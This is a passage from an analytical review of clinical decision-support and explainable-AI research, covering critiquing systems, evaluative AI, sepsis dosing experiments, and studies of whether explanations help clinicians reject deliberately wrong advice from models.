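Perry Miller's *Medical Plan-Analysis* (1983) describes ATTENDING, an early program of this type. It took a physician's own plan for an anaesthetic and discussed its risks and the trade-offs between them. Teachers were using it experimentally with anaesthesia residents. Miller saw social and legal advantages over programs that make their own decision and so, in effect, tell physicians how to practise. A grant summary in the research-funding database Grantome describes an intensive care version, VQ-ATTENDING, which was to critique a doctor's management of a patient on a ventilator.

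In *Critiquing*, Gertner (1996) applied the idea to emergencies. In her example, an inexperienced surgeon plans a CT scan for a patient who is bleeding from a gunshot wound in the abdomen. A senior colleague points out that an X-ray would give the same information faster, and suggests a second X-ray in case the bullet travelled up into the chest. Gertner's program, TraumaTIQ, was meant to give this sort of advice. It inferred the physician's goals from their planned actions, compared the plan with its own knowledge of trauma care, and produced a short comment if it found a significant error.

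Gertner compared TraumaTIQ's comments on 97 real treatment plans with those of three trauma experts. The program made 70% of the comments that at least two experts had made, but only 48% of those that a single expert had made. This suggests the program was better at finding the errors experts agreed on. The comparison does not show that physicians would have changed their plans or that patients would have done better.

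*How to translate therapeutic recommendations in clinical practice guidelines into rules* cites evidence that critiquing systems change practice more than systems that doctors have to consult. This may be due more to the interruption than to the critique, since busy doctors easily forget to consult a program. The paper also defines critiquing broadly, as criticism that appears whenever the software classifies an action as inadequate. The pump's soft-limit alert already fits that definition, because it responds to the dose the nurse has entered. It is a crude critique, since the pump checks the dose only against the limit. "10 times the order" is a better critique, and a nurse who has mistyped a dose needs nothing more, because the doctor has already chosen the dose and the nurse has no competing options to weigh.

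### Evidence for and against a hypothesis

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Tim Miller (2023) revived the approach for machine learning under the name "evaluative AI". He asks the reader to imagine two friends with good judgement. Bluster always announces the right decision and then defends it. Prudence asks what you are planning, gives evidence for and against it, does the same for any alternative you raise, and never gives an answer. When Miller described the two friends in a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster. The poll did not test whether people make better decisions with Prudence's kind of help.

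Miller's argument rests on how people work out what is wrong. They notice something surprising, think of possible causes, look for evidence for and against each, and settle on one for the time being. When software gives an explained recommendation, the doctor must also work out why it produced that output. Evaluative AI would help with the diagnosis itself. In Miller's example, software for skin lesions narrows seven possible diagnoses to three without ranking them. The doctor selects one, basal cell carcinoma, and sees that the lesion's position, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding support it, while its asymmetry, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it.

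One way to calculate such evidence is the weight of evidence, a measure of how much a finding should shift belief in a hypothesis:

weight = ln [ P(finding if the hypothesis is true) ÷ P(finding if it is false) ]

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. Suppose the doctor thinks the patient's blood pressure has fallen because the patient is short of fluid. In this example, which uses invented numbers, raising the patient's legs to send blood back to the heart improves the circulation in 80% of patients who are short of fluid and 20% of those who are not. An improvement therefore has a weight of ln(0.8 ÷ 0.2), or +1.39. Crackling sounds in the lungs, which may mean there is already too much fluid, occur in 20% of the first group and 40% of the second, so they have a weight of −0.69. If the patient has both findings and they are otherwise unrelated, the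 doctor can add the weights. The total of +0.69 doubles the odds that the patient is short of fluid, from even to two to one.

In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) tested an interface based on this measure. People who used it made more accurate decisions and relied less on the software than people given a recommendation or only an explanation. They were also slightly more likely than people given a recommendation to disregard the software when it was right. The result supports Miller's proposal in principle, but a treatment decision in intensive care involves more than choosing between hypotheses.

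Miller accepts that people who ignore recommendations may ignore evidence too, and that those who use the evidence will have to think harder. He cites experiments with designs that forced people to think, for instance by making them decide before they saw the recommendation. The designs slightly reduced reliance on wrong advice, and participants liked them least. He therefore recommends evaluative AI for infrequent decisions with serious consequences, where the person has time to explore the options. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) gives the same condition. A doctor reviewing a patient's treatment on a morning round may meet it, but a nurse facing a pump alert usually does not.

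### Ignoring, relying, considering and negotiating

In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) studied how intensive care clinicians respond to a verdict from software. They rebuilt the AI Clinician, the sepsis dosing system, from the records of 18,143 patients. They then asked 24 clinicians from one US hospital system to think aloud while each made treatment decisions on screen for four real past patients, one without the software's advice and three with it. Fifteen of the clinicians were senior physicians, and the rest were physicians in specialist training or advanced practice providers, who also make treatment decisions. The researchers chose moments when the software's advice differed from what most past clinicians had done.

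From the recordings they identified four patterns of behaviour:

| Pattern | Clinicians | Response to the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | It changed none of their 21 decisions |
| Negotiate | 12 | They took some parts and rejected, altered or delayed others |
| Consider | 3 | They followed it in 3 of 9 decisions and made the other 6 alone |
| Rely | 2 | They accepted at least part of it every time |

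Negotiation took several forms. In 14 of the group's 36 decisions, clinicians followed the advice on fluid or on vasopressors but not on both. Others agreed with the treatment but changed the dose or the timing. One did not object to a small dose of noradrenaline, but preferred to start with fluid and add the drug within a couple of hours if the blood pressure did not respond. Some of the changes reflected the software's odd fixed dose levels, such as 75 mL of fluid over four hours, which one doctor compared to "sprinkling water on her".

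Negotiating clinicians also rated the advice more useful than the others did (4.6 versus 2.8 out of 7). Seniority does not seem to explain who trusted the software, since both clinicians who always relied on it were senior physicians. Explanations raised usefulness ratings but did not noticeably change how often clinicians agreed with the advice.

The study supports the claim that experts assess the parts of a recommendation separately. But the advice left about 45 of 72 decisions unchanged across all four groups, including half of those made by the negotiators. The share of unchanged decisions might be lower with less contentious cases. Some clinicians also doubted themselves when they ignored the advice, or spent time puzzling over a recommendation before rejecting it.

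The researchers could not tell whether negotiation improved treatment decisions, because nobody knew which treatments were right. Following only part of a recommendation is not necessarily safer than following all of it. If a model has associated a small amount of fluid with survival only when patients also received a vasopressor, giving the fluid alone is not what the model recommended. But clinicians had good reason to hold back. Eleven of them said they would gather more information at the bedside, such as by raising the patient's legs or using ultrasound, and the software had no access to those results.

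### Eight kinds of cue

If clinicians use advice as material for their own reasoning, designers need to know how each piece of information affects that reasoning. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) divided the contents of a decision-support screen into "reasoning cues", single pieces of information that might influence a decision. They first joined six care teams on morning rounds in four hospitals and interviewed clinicians afterwards. They then asked 25 physicians in specialist training to think aloud about four complex sepsis patients. Each physician saw three of seven prototype screens, which combined eight cues in different ways, and worked through one case without a prototype.

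| Cue | What it did to physicians' reasoning |
|---|---|
| Features the patient shares with similar patients | No influence observed |
| Unusual features of the patient | Prompted another look at contradictory signs |
| Risk score | A high or low score confirmed a plan; a middling one encouraged physicians to gather more information |
| Difference in risk between plans | Tipped the choice; where there was no difference, it reassured them that either plan was reasonable |
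| How often past clinicians chose a plan | A common choice reassured them; a rare one made them think again |
| Whether past clinicians mostly agreed on one plan | Agreement swayed them; disagreement suggested that there was no single right answer |
| Mention of a plan | Led them to consider it |
| Recommended plan | Led them to accept it, adapt it or find reasons to reject it |

The cue about unusual features comes closest to what advocates of this view hope for. One patient's record listed heart valve disease, which would be a reason to limit fluid, but a recent scan had found no significant valve problem. The software flagged the old diagnosis as unusual for five physicians. This led four of them to look for further evidence, decide that the diagnosis no longer mattered, and conclude that she could tolerate more fluid, a bolder decision than the model would have suggested. None of the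 six physicians who treated her without the software gave more than a litre.

Physicians also used some recommendations they disliked. One was surprised by a suggestion to stop both fluid and vasopressors, and looked for a reason it might make sense. The physician realised the sedative propofol could be causing the low blood pressure, and decided to give some fluid and then stop treatment if the patient improved.

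But a screen that avoids giving a verdict can still influence treatment. For a patient who was retaining fluid, every prototype mentioned diuretics, drugs that remove fluid through the urine. Twelve of the 19 physicians who saw a prototype considered diuretics, compared with one of the six who did not, and nine of the twelve prescribed them. This may have been a useful reminder. In another case, many physicians were choosing between fluid and a vasopressor for an 87-year-old woman. All those who saw that most past clinicians had avoided vasopressors gave fluid. The clinician who treated her had given a diuretic, which removes fluid. The study cannot show who was right, but it does show that a statistic about colleagues can settle a decision on its own. A doctor in the 2023 study, who was "highly suspect of what other people do", had objected to such statistics for this reason.

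Physicians saw little use for cues, except as confirmation, in decisions that guidelines already settle, such as giving antibiotics at the first suspicion of sepsis. They were more interested in cues for decisions where practice varies, such as how much fluid to give or which treatment to withdraw first as a patient recovers. One clinician called their unit "an evidence-free zone". Several wanted to form their own impression before seeing anything from the software.

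The cue also had to fit what the physician was trying to achieve. A predicted risk of death suited one participant, while another was thinking about how to get patients off vasopressors. Options that no reasonable doctor would choose irritated participants. For difficult cases, they most wanted what one called "true data", concrete statistics from similar patients. However, many considered the cases routine, although the researchers had chosen them for their complexity, so software that offers help only when a doctor wants it may offer it too late.

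These patterns are suggestive at best, because there were only five or six decisions for each combination of patient and screen. The researchers also did not measure whether any cue led to better treatment.

### A model that was weaker in complex cases

Sivaraman and colleagues set out to measure that in an October 2026 paper. They used the sepsis model described earlier, which recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate among similar past patients. They first checked the model against the records of 6,928 patients it had not been trained on.

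They could not observe what would have happened if doctors had obeyed the model, so they estimated it by giving more weight to patients whose doctors happened to do what it recommended. The weight at each point in a patient's stay is a product over the four-hour steps so far:

weight = product of [ P(model's policy gives this treatment) ÷ P(doctors give this treatment) ]

For example, if at each of two steps the policy would choose the treatment the patient received with probability 0.9, and doctors would choose it with probability 0.5, the weight is 1.8 × 1.8, or 3.24. Survival scored 15 points and death scored −15, with small adjustments for changes in organ failure along the way. The evaluation compares the model's weighted average score with the doctors' average score.

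| Patients | Number | Model's advantage over doctors in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 6,928 | +2.97 (1.22 to 4.61) |
| Very different treatments all seemed plausible | 2,767 | −1.43 (−4.21 to 1.83) |
| Abnormal results in at least five body systems | 1,465 | −2.98 (−6.24 to 1.38) |
| Many treatments seemed plausible | 1,104 | −1.70 (−4.97 to 3.72) |
| Severe organ failure | 1,819 | +2.37 (−1.28 to 5.37) |

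The model did better than past doctors on average. It did significantly worse in complex cases than in other cases when complexity was defined as widely differing options or many abnormal results. The intervals for those groups include zero, so it is unclear whether the model did worse than the doctors in them. Severe illness had no such effect, which suggests that the difficulty came from conflicting information and not simply from sicker patients.

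Doctors would therefore get the weakest advice in the cases where they most want help. An average track record would hide this. The problem is hard to avoid because unusual patients have few close matches in any set of records. As with the AI Clinician, the estimate also assumes that the records capture why doctors chose each treatment.

### One recommendation against several options

The researchers then tested how physicians use such imperfect advice. Physicians read descriptions of six complex patients, drawn from real records, and chose among 14 to 16 plans for each patient's next four hours. The plans were arranged on a grid with fluid along one side and vasopressors along the other. Five intensive care specialists, who did not see the software's advice, had rated every plan from 1 (most likely to harm) to 7 (most likely to help). A choice counted as optimal if it had the highest rating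 for that patient.

Researchers randomly assigned 228 US critical care physicians to see a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. Each physician treated four to six patients and received no advice for one of them, chosen at random. The researchers expected the less prescriptive formats to protect physicians' own reasoning.

| Format | Optimal choices | Expected if physicians had always followed the advice |
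|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw one recommended treatment made significantly better choices than those who saw options to avoid. They also did better than physicians who saw options to consider and physicians who had no advice, but those differences could be due to chance. Neither of the other two formats differed significantly from no advice. A hospital could not conclude from the main comparison that any version of this software improves treatment.

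The significant result also depends somewhat on how the researchers scored the decisions. They had registered a plan to analyse the full seven-point ratings, but the main text instead reports the share of optimal choices, which is easier to interpret. On the original measure, the difference between one recommendation and options to avoid only just reached significance (p = 0.049, compared with p = 0.002 for the share of optimal choices). In a further analysis that counted "good enough" choices and adjusted for the quality of the advice, the single recommendation did lead to better decisions than no advice. Because the researchers ran several such analyses, that result is more a reason to run another trial than a reliable finding.

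Which plan is "optimal" is a matter of opinion. The specialists had to discuss 28 of the 88 plans because their ratings differed by more than three points, and for some patients even the best plan scored only 5. Nobody could observe whether a patient would have survived.

### How poor advice led to better plans

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did far better than the recommendation alone (56.3% against 31.8%). A single plan is either optimal or not, so 31.8% implies that the software was right in about two of the six cases. Physicians could have reached 56.3% by ignoring bad advice, but then their results and choices should have been much like those of physicians with no advice.

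Instead, physicians changed how often they chose plans close to the recommended one. The researchers called a plan "adjacent" if it was one step from the recommended plan on the grid, for example the same fluid with one vasopressor instead of none. When the advice was poor, 38.8% of choices were adjacent plans, compared with 25.5% among physicians without advice. When the advice was good, the share was 21.3%, compared with 48.7% without advice. The increase under poor advice could be due to chance on its own, but the difference between the two effects is very unlikely to be. Under poor advice, adjacent plans were much more likely to be optimal than plans further away.

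One of the patients was a 63-year-old woman with a kidney infection, a blood pressure of 71/53 and faint crackles in her lungs. She had already received a litre of fluid. Her low blood pressure needed urgent treatment, but more fluid might have made her breathing worse. Physicians who saw the recommended treatment were 24 percentage points more likely than those without advice to choose a conditional plan, in which they would start a vasopressor only if she did not respond to fluid. None of the twelve treatments the software could recommend was conditional. Sivaraman and colleagues call this response "advice adaptation", and think it happens when a surprising recommendation makes physicians reassess the patient and then move partway towards the recommendation.

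Some of the written comments fit that account. Seven participants, five of whom had seen the single recommendation, said the advice made them think harder about the patient. One "felt like someone else was watching over me judging my decision". The other formats seem to have taken attention away from the patient. Opposing alternatives confused several physicians who saw options to consider, and 23 who saw options to avoid would have preferred to know what to do.

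The same group also seemed to rely too much on the advice. Physicians chose exactly the recommended plan in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% without advice, and the increase was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor. Some adapted bad advice, while others followed it unchanged. The option formats did not prevent this. Physicians shown options to consider moved towards the listed plans, whether good or poor. When the software warned against a good plan, the share who chose it fell from 15.5% to 4.1%.

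Adaptation may also have worked partly because of the particular cases. A physician who compromises with the software will often reach the best plan if the recommendation is only one step away from it, but will end up with another poor plan if the recommendation is three steps away. The researchers added this analysis after collecting the data, and six patients and one model are too few to show how often real errors are small enough to correct this way.

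### A verdict as material for reasoning

In the experiment, physicians treated advice as something to work with, as the two earlier studies suggested. But withholding a verdict did not help them reason, and a plain recommendation was at least as useful as a list, which weakens the case for leaving the verdict out. Miller reports a study of anaesthesia residents that may help explain this. Residents who fixed on one idea did badly, but those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. Those who decided best jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. A single recommendation may give an experienced physician a conclusion to test in this way.

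Software that supports reasoning instead of giving a verdict would depend on its users' expertise. Nearly all the participants had at least five years in intensive care, and most worked in university hospitals. A newly qualified doctor might lack the knowledge to see what is wrong with a recommendation, and 15 of the participants thought the software would be most useful to less experienced staff.

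The experiment also did not test Miller's proposal. It varied how many treatments the software named and whether it recommended or advised against them. The software never asked for the physician's own plan or gave evidence for and against it, and the researchers did not vary the explanation. In the written comments, 23 participants asked for a causal explanation of the advice, and four asked how accurate the software was.

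Sivaraman and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the screen shows the most direct advice first and more options on request. It could also warn physicians when a case is of the complex type in which the model performs poorly. A critique could be added to the same screen. If the doctor in the noradrenaline example entered a plan for the falling blood pressure, it might read:

> Plan: noradrenaline 0.2, no fluid. For: the last increase raised the pressure within ten minutes. Against: urine output is falling, and since yesterday the patient has lost 1.2 litres more than they have received. Not recorded: response to leg raise.

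The last item could be the most valuable, because it sends the doctor to the bedside for information that the software lacks. But the software can critique a plan only after the doctor enters it. At three in the morning, a doctor may tell the nurse to double the noradrenaline before entering the plan, and the critique would arrive after the dose had changed.

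## Do explanations help clinicians reject wrong advice?

When several teams gave clinicians advice that the researchers knew was wrong, adding explanations usually made little difference. Some of the explanations, though, could not have revealed the error, no matter how carefully a clinician read them. In the October 2026 sepsis experiment, some physicians turned a poor recommendation into a better plan, but others copied it. Advocates of explanations expect them to help the physicians who would otherwise copy, because a doctor who sees why the software recommends more noradrenaline should be able to notice a bad reason.

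### Measuring reliance

The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong recommendations clinicians follow, and the under-reliance rate is the share of right recommendations they reject. A stricter version of each rate counts only decisions the advice could have changed. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) used this version with 46 physicians who answered dermatology questions before and after seeing a language model's answer. When a physician was wrong at first and the model was right, the physician adopted the model's answer 64.3% of the time, so the under-reliance rate was 35.7%. When the physician was right at first and the model was wrong, the physician gave up the right answer 35.4% of the time, which is the over-reliance rate.

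How often clinicians agree with the system combines how often they accept right advice with how often they accept wrong advice, so agreement can rise while decisions get worse. Suppose a system gives yes-or-no advice on 100 patients and is right about 70 of them. Because there are only two possible answers, a clinician who rejects the advice decides wrongly for any of those 70 patients and correctly for any of the other 30.

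| Display | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Agreement with the system | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 60 of 70 | 10 of 30 | 70% | 80% |
| Advice with an explanation | 63 of 70 | 20 of 30 | 83% | 73% |

A manufacturer that measured only agreement would call the explanation a success, though seven more patients get the wrong decision. Overall accuracy can mislead too. If the system were right about 95 patients in 100, and clinicians followed right and wrong advice at the same rates as in the table, the explanation would raise the number of correct decisions from about 85 to 87. Yet clinicians would follow wrong advice twice as often as before. Chanda and colleagues therefore want researchers to report separately what clinicians do when the system is wrong.

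With drug doses, there is often no agreed right answer to score against. Researchers can instead measure the dose shift, which is how far a prescription lies from the one a doctor would have written unaided. If the same doctor prescribes before and after seeing the advice, the shift can also be a fraction of the distance to the advised dose:

influence = (final dose − initial dose) ÷ (advised dose − initial dose)

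An influence score of 0 means that the doctor ignored the advice, and 1 means that the doctor adopted it completely. A doctor who first chooses noradrenaline at 0.1 mcg/kg/min, sees a recommendation of 0.3 and settles on 0.15 has a score of 0.25. The score does not measure whether the change was good for the patient.

Most research on explanations in healthcare doesn't measure whether clinicians reject wrong advice. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) covers 82 studies with users. Thirty-three measured understanding, about 30 measured trust, mostly by asking people to rate it, and 23 measured how well people did the task. Only two measured reliance, but the review defines reliance narrowly, as willingness to hand over control, and counts changes of decision separately. It also excludes studies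 with simulated systems, where researchers can most easily plant errors. Even so, the emphasis on trust is a problem, because a clinician who trusts every recommendation would score as well on a trust questionnaire as one who trusts only the right ones.

### The rescue argument

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, set out the usual reasoning for why explanations should rescue clinicians from bad advice. A clinician receives an unsafe recommendation with an explanation, notices something wrong with the explanation, and rejects the recommendation. For this to work, four things have to be true:

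1. The clinician reads the reason.
2. The reason is faithful to what the software did.
3. The reason reveals the error to someone with the clinician's knowledge.
4. The clinician acts on the discovery and rejects the advice.

Explanations reveal some errors much more easily than others. If the software recommends more noradrenaline because of the false blood pressure reading at 14:05, an explanation that shows the reading and its time will reveal the mistake to the nurse who was drawing blood. The error is harder to see when every reading is correct but the model has learned a misleading association, perhaps because doctors in its training data gave high doses to patients who were likely to survive anyway. The explanation will then list low blood pressure and high lactate, which are both true and sensible reasons to treat shock, so a doctor could read it carefully and find nothing wrong.

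### The Imperial College experiments

The Imperial College researchers behind the AI Clinician have run the experiments closest to the noradrenaline case. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive care doctors to prescribe an hour's fluid and vasopressor for patients on a computer screen. Each doctor treated 16 patients, the first four for practice. For some patients, the doctors saw only the clinical data. For others, they also saw either what past doctors had given similar patients, the AI Clinician's recommended doses, or those doses with an explanation. The researchers compared the doses different doctors chose for the same patient.

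| Information added to the patient's data | Shift in fluid dose (mL/h) | Shift in vasopressor dose (mcg/kg/min) |
|---|---|---|
| Past doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI recommendation | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI recommendation with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The recommendation changed what doctors prescribed, but adding an explanation did not measurably change its influence, perhaps because the recommendation alone had already changed their prescriptions as much as they were willing to. They also spent little extra time on the explanation, averaging 83 seconds per patient with it and 79 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

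The explanation also gave no reason for the dose, which is what a doctor would most want to question. It gave a reason only for the group in which the AI Clinician had placed the patient, by listing the five measurements on which the patient was closest to that group's average. Several doctors commented that the listed measurements did not seem physiologically plausible.

Doctors rated the usefulness of the explanations at about 2 out of 5 on average. These ratings did not predict how closely a doctor followed the explained advice. The experiment could not measure over-reliance because nobody knew the right doses. A shift of 85 mL/h may have helped some patients and harmed others.

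The same group then tested clearly dangerous advice in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025). Thirty-eight physicians worked in a mock intensive care ward, where they could examine a mannequin, read a chart and a monitor, and question a nurse played by a researcher. Each treated six patients with sepsis, prescribing fluid and noradrenaline before and after seeing a recommendation. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves, giving each physician four safe and two unsafe ones. One unsafe recommendation sharply increased the vasopressor for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves whose blood pressure was already high. After each case, the physician said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out.

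Physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and would have let about 13 of 76 go ahead. The 92% reported in the paper's abstract also counts physicians who asked for a senior colleague's opinion. A senior colleague would probably have stopped the advice, though the experiment did not test that. Physicians also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. Some of these refusals may have been reasonable, because physicians prescribed very different doses for the same patient before seeing any advice.

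Physicians with under five years in intensive care asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases, compared with 28% for more experienced physicians. For one of the two unsafe recommendations, the nurse then made up to three scripted attempts to change the physician's mind. Only two physicians, both junior, switched from stopping the advice to accepting it.

Unsafe advice still affected what physicians prescribed. On average, they changed the noradrenaline dose by 0.08 mcg/kg/min after unsafe advice and by 0.01 after safe advice. The larger change is nearly as large as the whole prescribed dose in the invented case. The unsafe recommendations were further from normal practice, so doses could shift more towards them, and the physicians they influenced most tended to ask for a second opinion. But a count of stopped recommendations would not include a physician who refuses an extreme dose and still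 moves partway towards it.

Each recommendation came with four explanations on the same screen: how much better the recommended dose scored than the alternatives, the predicted effect on short-term mortality, the five most important inputs, and the three past cases that had influenced the system most. Every physician had these explanations, so the 83% cannot show whether they helped.

To find out whether the physicians used the explanations, the researchers asked all 38 to wear eye-tracking glasses. Nagendran and colleagues reported the results in 2024 for the 19 physicians whose glasses worked properly. They counted fixations, which are moments when the eyes rest on one place. Physicians made an average of 962 fixations on the screen when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe, an increase of 37%. Fixations on the explanations averaged 94 for unsafe advice and 75 for safe advice,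 a difference that could be due to chance.

The average rose by a quarter, and the researchers later calculated that they had too few participants to detect a real difference. These figures therefore do not show that physicians ignored the explanations when the advice was unsafe.

A more serious limitation is that the safe and unsafe recommendations for each patient came with identical explanations. Physicians could not tell a safe dose from a dangerous one by comparing the explanations, though they might at most have noticed that an ordinary reason did not justify an extreme dose. Those who only glanced at the explanations may have correctly judged them to be of little help. The study therefore provides some evidence about whether physicians read explanations, but very little about whether explanations that helped expose an unsafe dose would have helped them.

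Physicians rated the explanations much higher than in the earlier study, with an average usefulness of 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4. But the ratings were unrelated to how much a physician had looked at each explanation. In both experiments, therefore, doctors' opinions of explanations poorly predicted how they used them. This weakens the evidence from interviews and preference surveys in which clinicians ask for reasons.

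The physicians probably caught most of the unsafe advice simply by comparing it with the dose they had already chosen after examining the patient. An extreme recommendation would have looked wrong at once. They did not look at the chart or the monitor more after unsafe advice than after safe advice, though they might have if they had been trying to work out what had gone wrong. Festor and colleagues accept that, because they used extreme doses, their results may overestimate how often doctors would stop bad advice. A recommendation to raise noradrenaline from 0.1 to 0.2 when the patient needs fluid would be much harder to recognise as wrong.

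### Errors in X-rays and prescriptions

Clinicians in other fields have caught far fewer planted errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. In another study, which Nagendran and colleagues cite in a 2023 paper, only 10% of 50 general practitioners correctly disagreed with wrong advice about a skin problem.

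These results show how strong automation bias can be, but not how explanations affect it. To measure that, researchers have to compare wrong advice given with and without reasons. Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) did this in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, in which 220 US clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, chose antidepressants for invented patients. Five specialists had scored each drug for each patient as a best (1), fair (0.5) or poor (0) choice, and the wrong recommendations were drugs they considered poor choices. One such recommendation was venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure, a condition that makes the drug less suitable.

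The researchers tried three kinds of explanation. The first highlighted four aspects of the patient's history that had supposedly led to the recommendation. The second gave prescribing rules of thumb, such as favouring a sedating drug for a patient who cannot sleep. The third was a placebo, a statement only that the recommendation was based on the patient's diagnostic codes, to test whether clinicians would respond to any explanation at all.

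| What clinicians saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No recommendation | 35.7% |
| Wrong recommendation, no explanation | 29.8% |
| Wrong recommendation, placebo explanation | 31.1% |
| Wrong recommendation, features of the patient's history | 26.2% |
| Wrong recommendation, rules of thumb | 32.7% |

The score was 35.7% with no advice, 29.8% with wrong advice alone, and 26.2% with wrong advice plus an explanation. The difference between the last two was not significant. The study gives good evidence that wrong recommendations did harm and that the explanations did not prevent it, but only weak evidence that highlighting the patient's features made the harm worse. People sometimes cite the fall from 35.7% to 26.2% as proof that explanations make wrong advice more dangerous, but that fall includes the effect of the wrong advice itself.

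The clinicians also made little use of good advice. Always taking the top recommendation would have scored 66.7%, but clinicians who saw a correct recommendation averaged 38.4%, not significantly better than those who saw none. Explanations did not help here either. With correct advice, clinicians scored 39.4% without an explanation and 39.7% when they saw the features of the patient's history.

A larger body of research on medical images suggests the same. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial by Jabbour and colleagues (*JAMA*, 2023), in which clinicians diagnosed patients in written cases with help from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. The biased advice made their diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

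One reason may be that people respond to the presence of an explanation more than to its content. Nagendran and colleagues cite an experiment with non-clinicians in which advice influenced people more when it came with an explanation, but good and poor explanations had about the same effect. If clinicians behave the same way, a bad explanation will make wrong advice more persuasive.

### Errors from language models

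*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course that included training on how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

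Physicians offered error-free recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those offered recommendations that included errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the average loss in those cases was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants consulted the model, so the loss among physicians who read the flawed advice may have been larger. No group received the wrong answers without the accompanying text, so the trial cannot show whether the model's reasoning made them more convincing.

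The best evidence in favour of explanations comes from radiology. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports a 2026 experiment in which Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups. One group worked alone, and the other three each received GPT-4's advice in a different form: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 real cases from images and a short description. The researchers did not correct GPT-4's mistakes.

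Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were correct 12.2 percentage points more often than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw a plain diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists to identify and correct the model's errors. However, their own figures do not support this when compared with the plain diagnosis:

| Format of the advice | Cases in which the model was right | Wrong diagnosis with a faulty explanation: share followed |
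|---|---|---|
| Plain diagnosis | 75% | 30.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 30.4% |
| Ranked list of five | 65% | 80.0% |

Radiologists followed wrong advice about equally often with and without the step-by-step reasoning. They were more accurate with it partly because GPT-4 was right about one more case in 20 when it had to reason step by step, and partly because they followed right advice more often, especially when the explanation contained mistakes. In those cases, they followed 94.0% of the right diagnoses with step-by-step reasoning, compared with 81.2% with the plain format. The step-by-step group was still more accurate after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the advice, but it had no significant advantage in the cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong.

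Faulty reasoning apparently did not make the radiologists less likely to accept a correct diagnosis. When shown step-by-step reasoning, they followed 90.8% of correct diagnoses if the reasoning was sound and 94.0% if it was faulty. This did no harm when the diagnosis was correct, and the radiologists may have recognised it from the image without the text. But a reader who misses mistakes in the reasoning behind a correct diagnosis may also miss them when the diagnosis is wrong.

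The ranked list did worst at protecting radiologists from error, though advocates of decision support often recommend presenting several options. This result deserves limited weight because the model was wrong about only seven of the 20 cases in this format and four or five in the others, and the cases it got wrong were not all the same across formats.

*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025) also found that longer reasoning did not help. Correct suggestions from a model improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians, but biased suggestions greatly reduced that benefit, and adding step-by-step reasoning did not restore it.

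Citations seem a safer kind of reason, because a physician can read the source. In the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues, each answer came with passages from guidelines and a textbook, and physicians judged whether each passage supported the answer. They were more accurate after seeing the answers and passages, rising from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the model was wrong and the physician had been right, the outcome depended heavily on how the physician judged the passages:

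| Physician's view of the cited passages | Kept their own right answer |
|---|---|
| None supported the model's wrong answer | 23 of 25 (92%) |
| At least one supported it | 8 of 23 (35%) |

A passage can be about the right disease and the right drug without containing the fact that would settle the question. Chanda and colleagues suggest that citing such a passage may be more dangerous than citing nothing, because it makes a wrong answer look checked. But they did not assign good and bad citations at random, so physicians who already found the wrong answer convincing may have been more inclined both to see support in the passages and to change their answers. The percentages are also imprecise because they come from only 48 decisions.

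Current models are much more capable than GPT-4, GPT-4o and the Llama 4 model that answered the dermatology questions, and they make fewer mistakes. But clinicians still have to catch the mistakes that remain, and they may find this harder when mistakes are rare because they have less reason to expect one.

### Which steps the experiments test

Few of these experiments test the same part of the rescue argument, so they cannot simply be added together.

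| Experiment | Did the researchers know which advice was wrong? | Did anyone get the advice with little or no explanation? | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nagendran and colleagues, 2023 | No | Yes | Whether a reason changes the decision |
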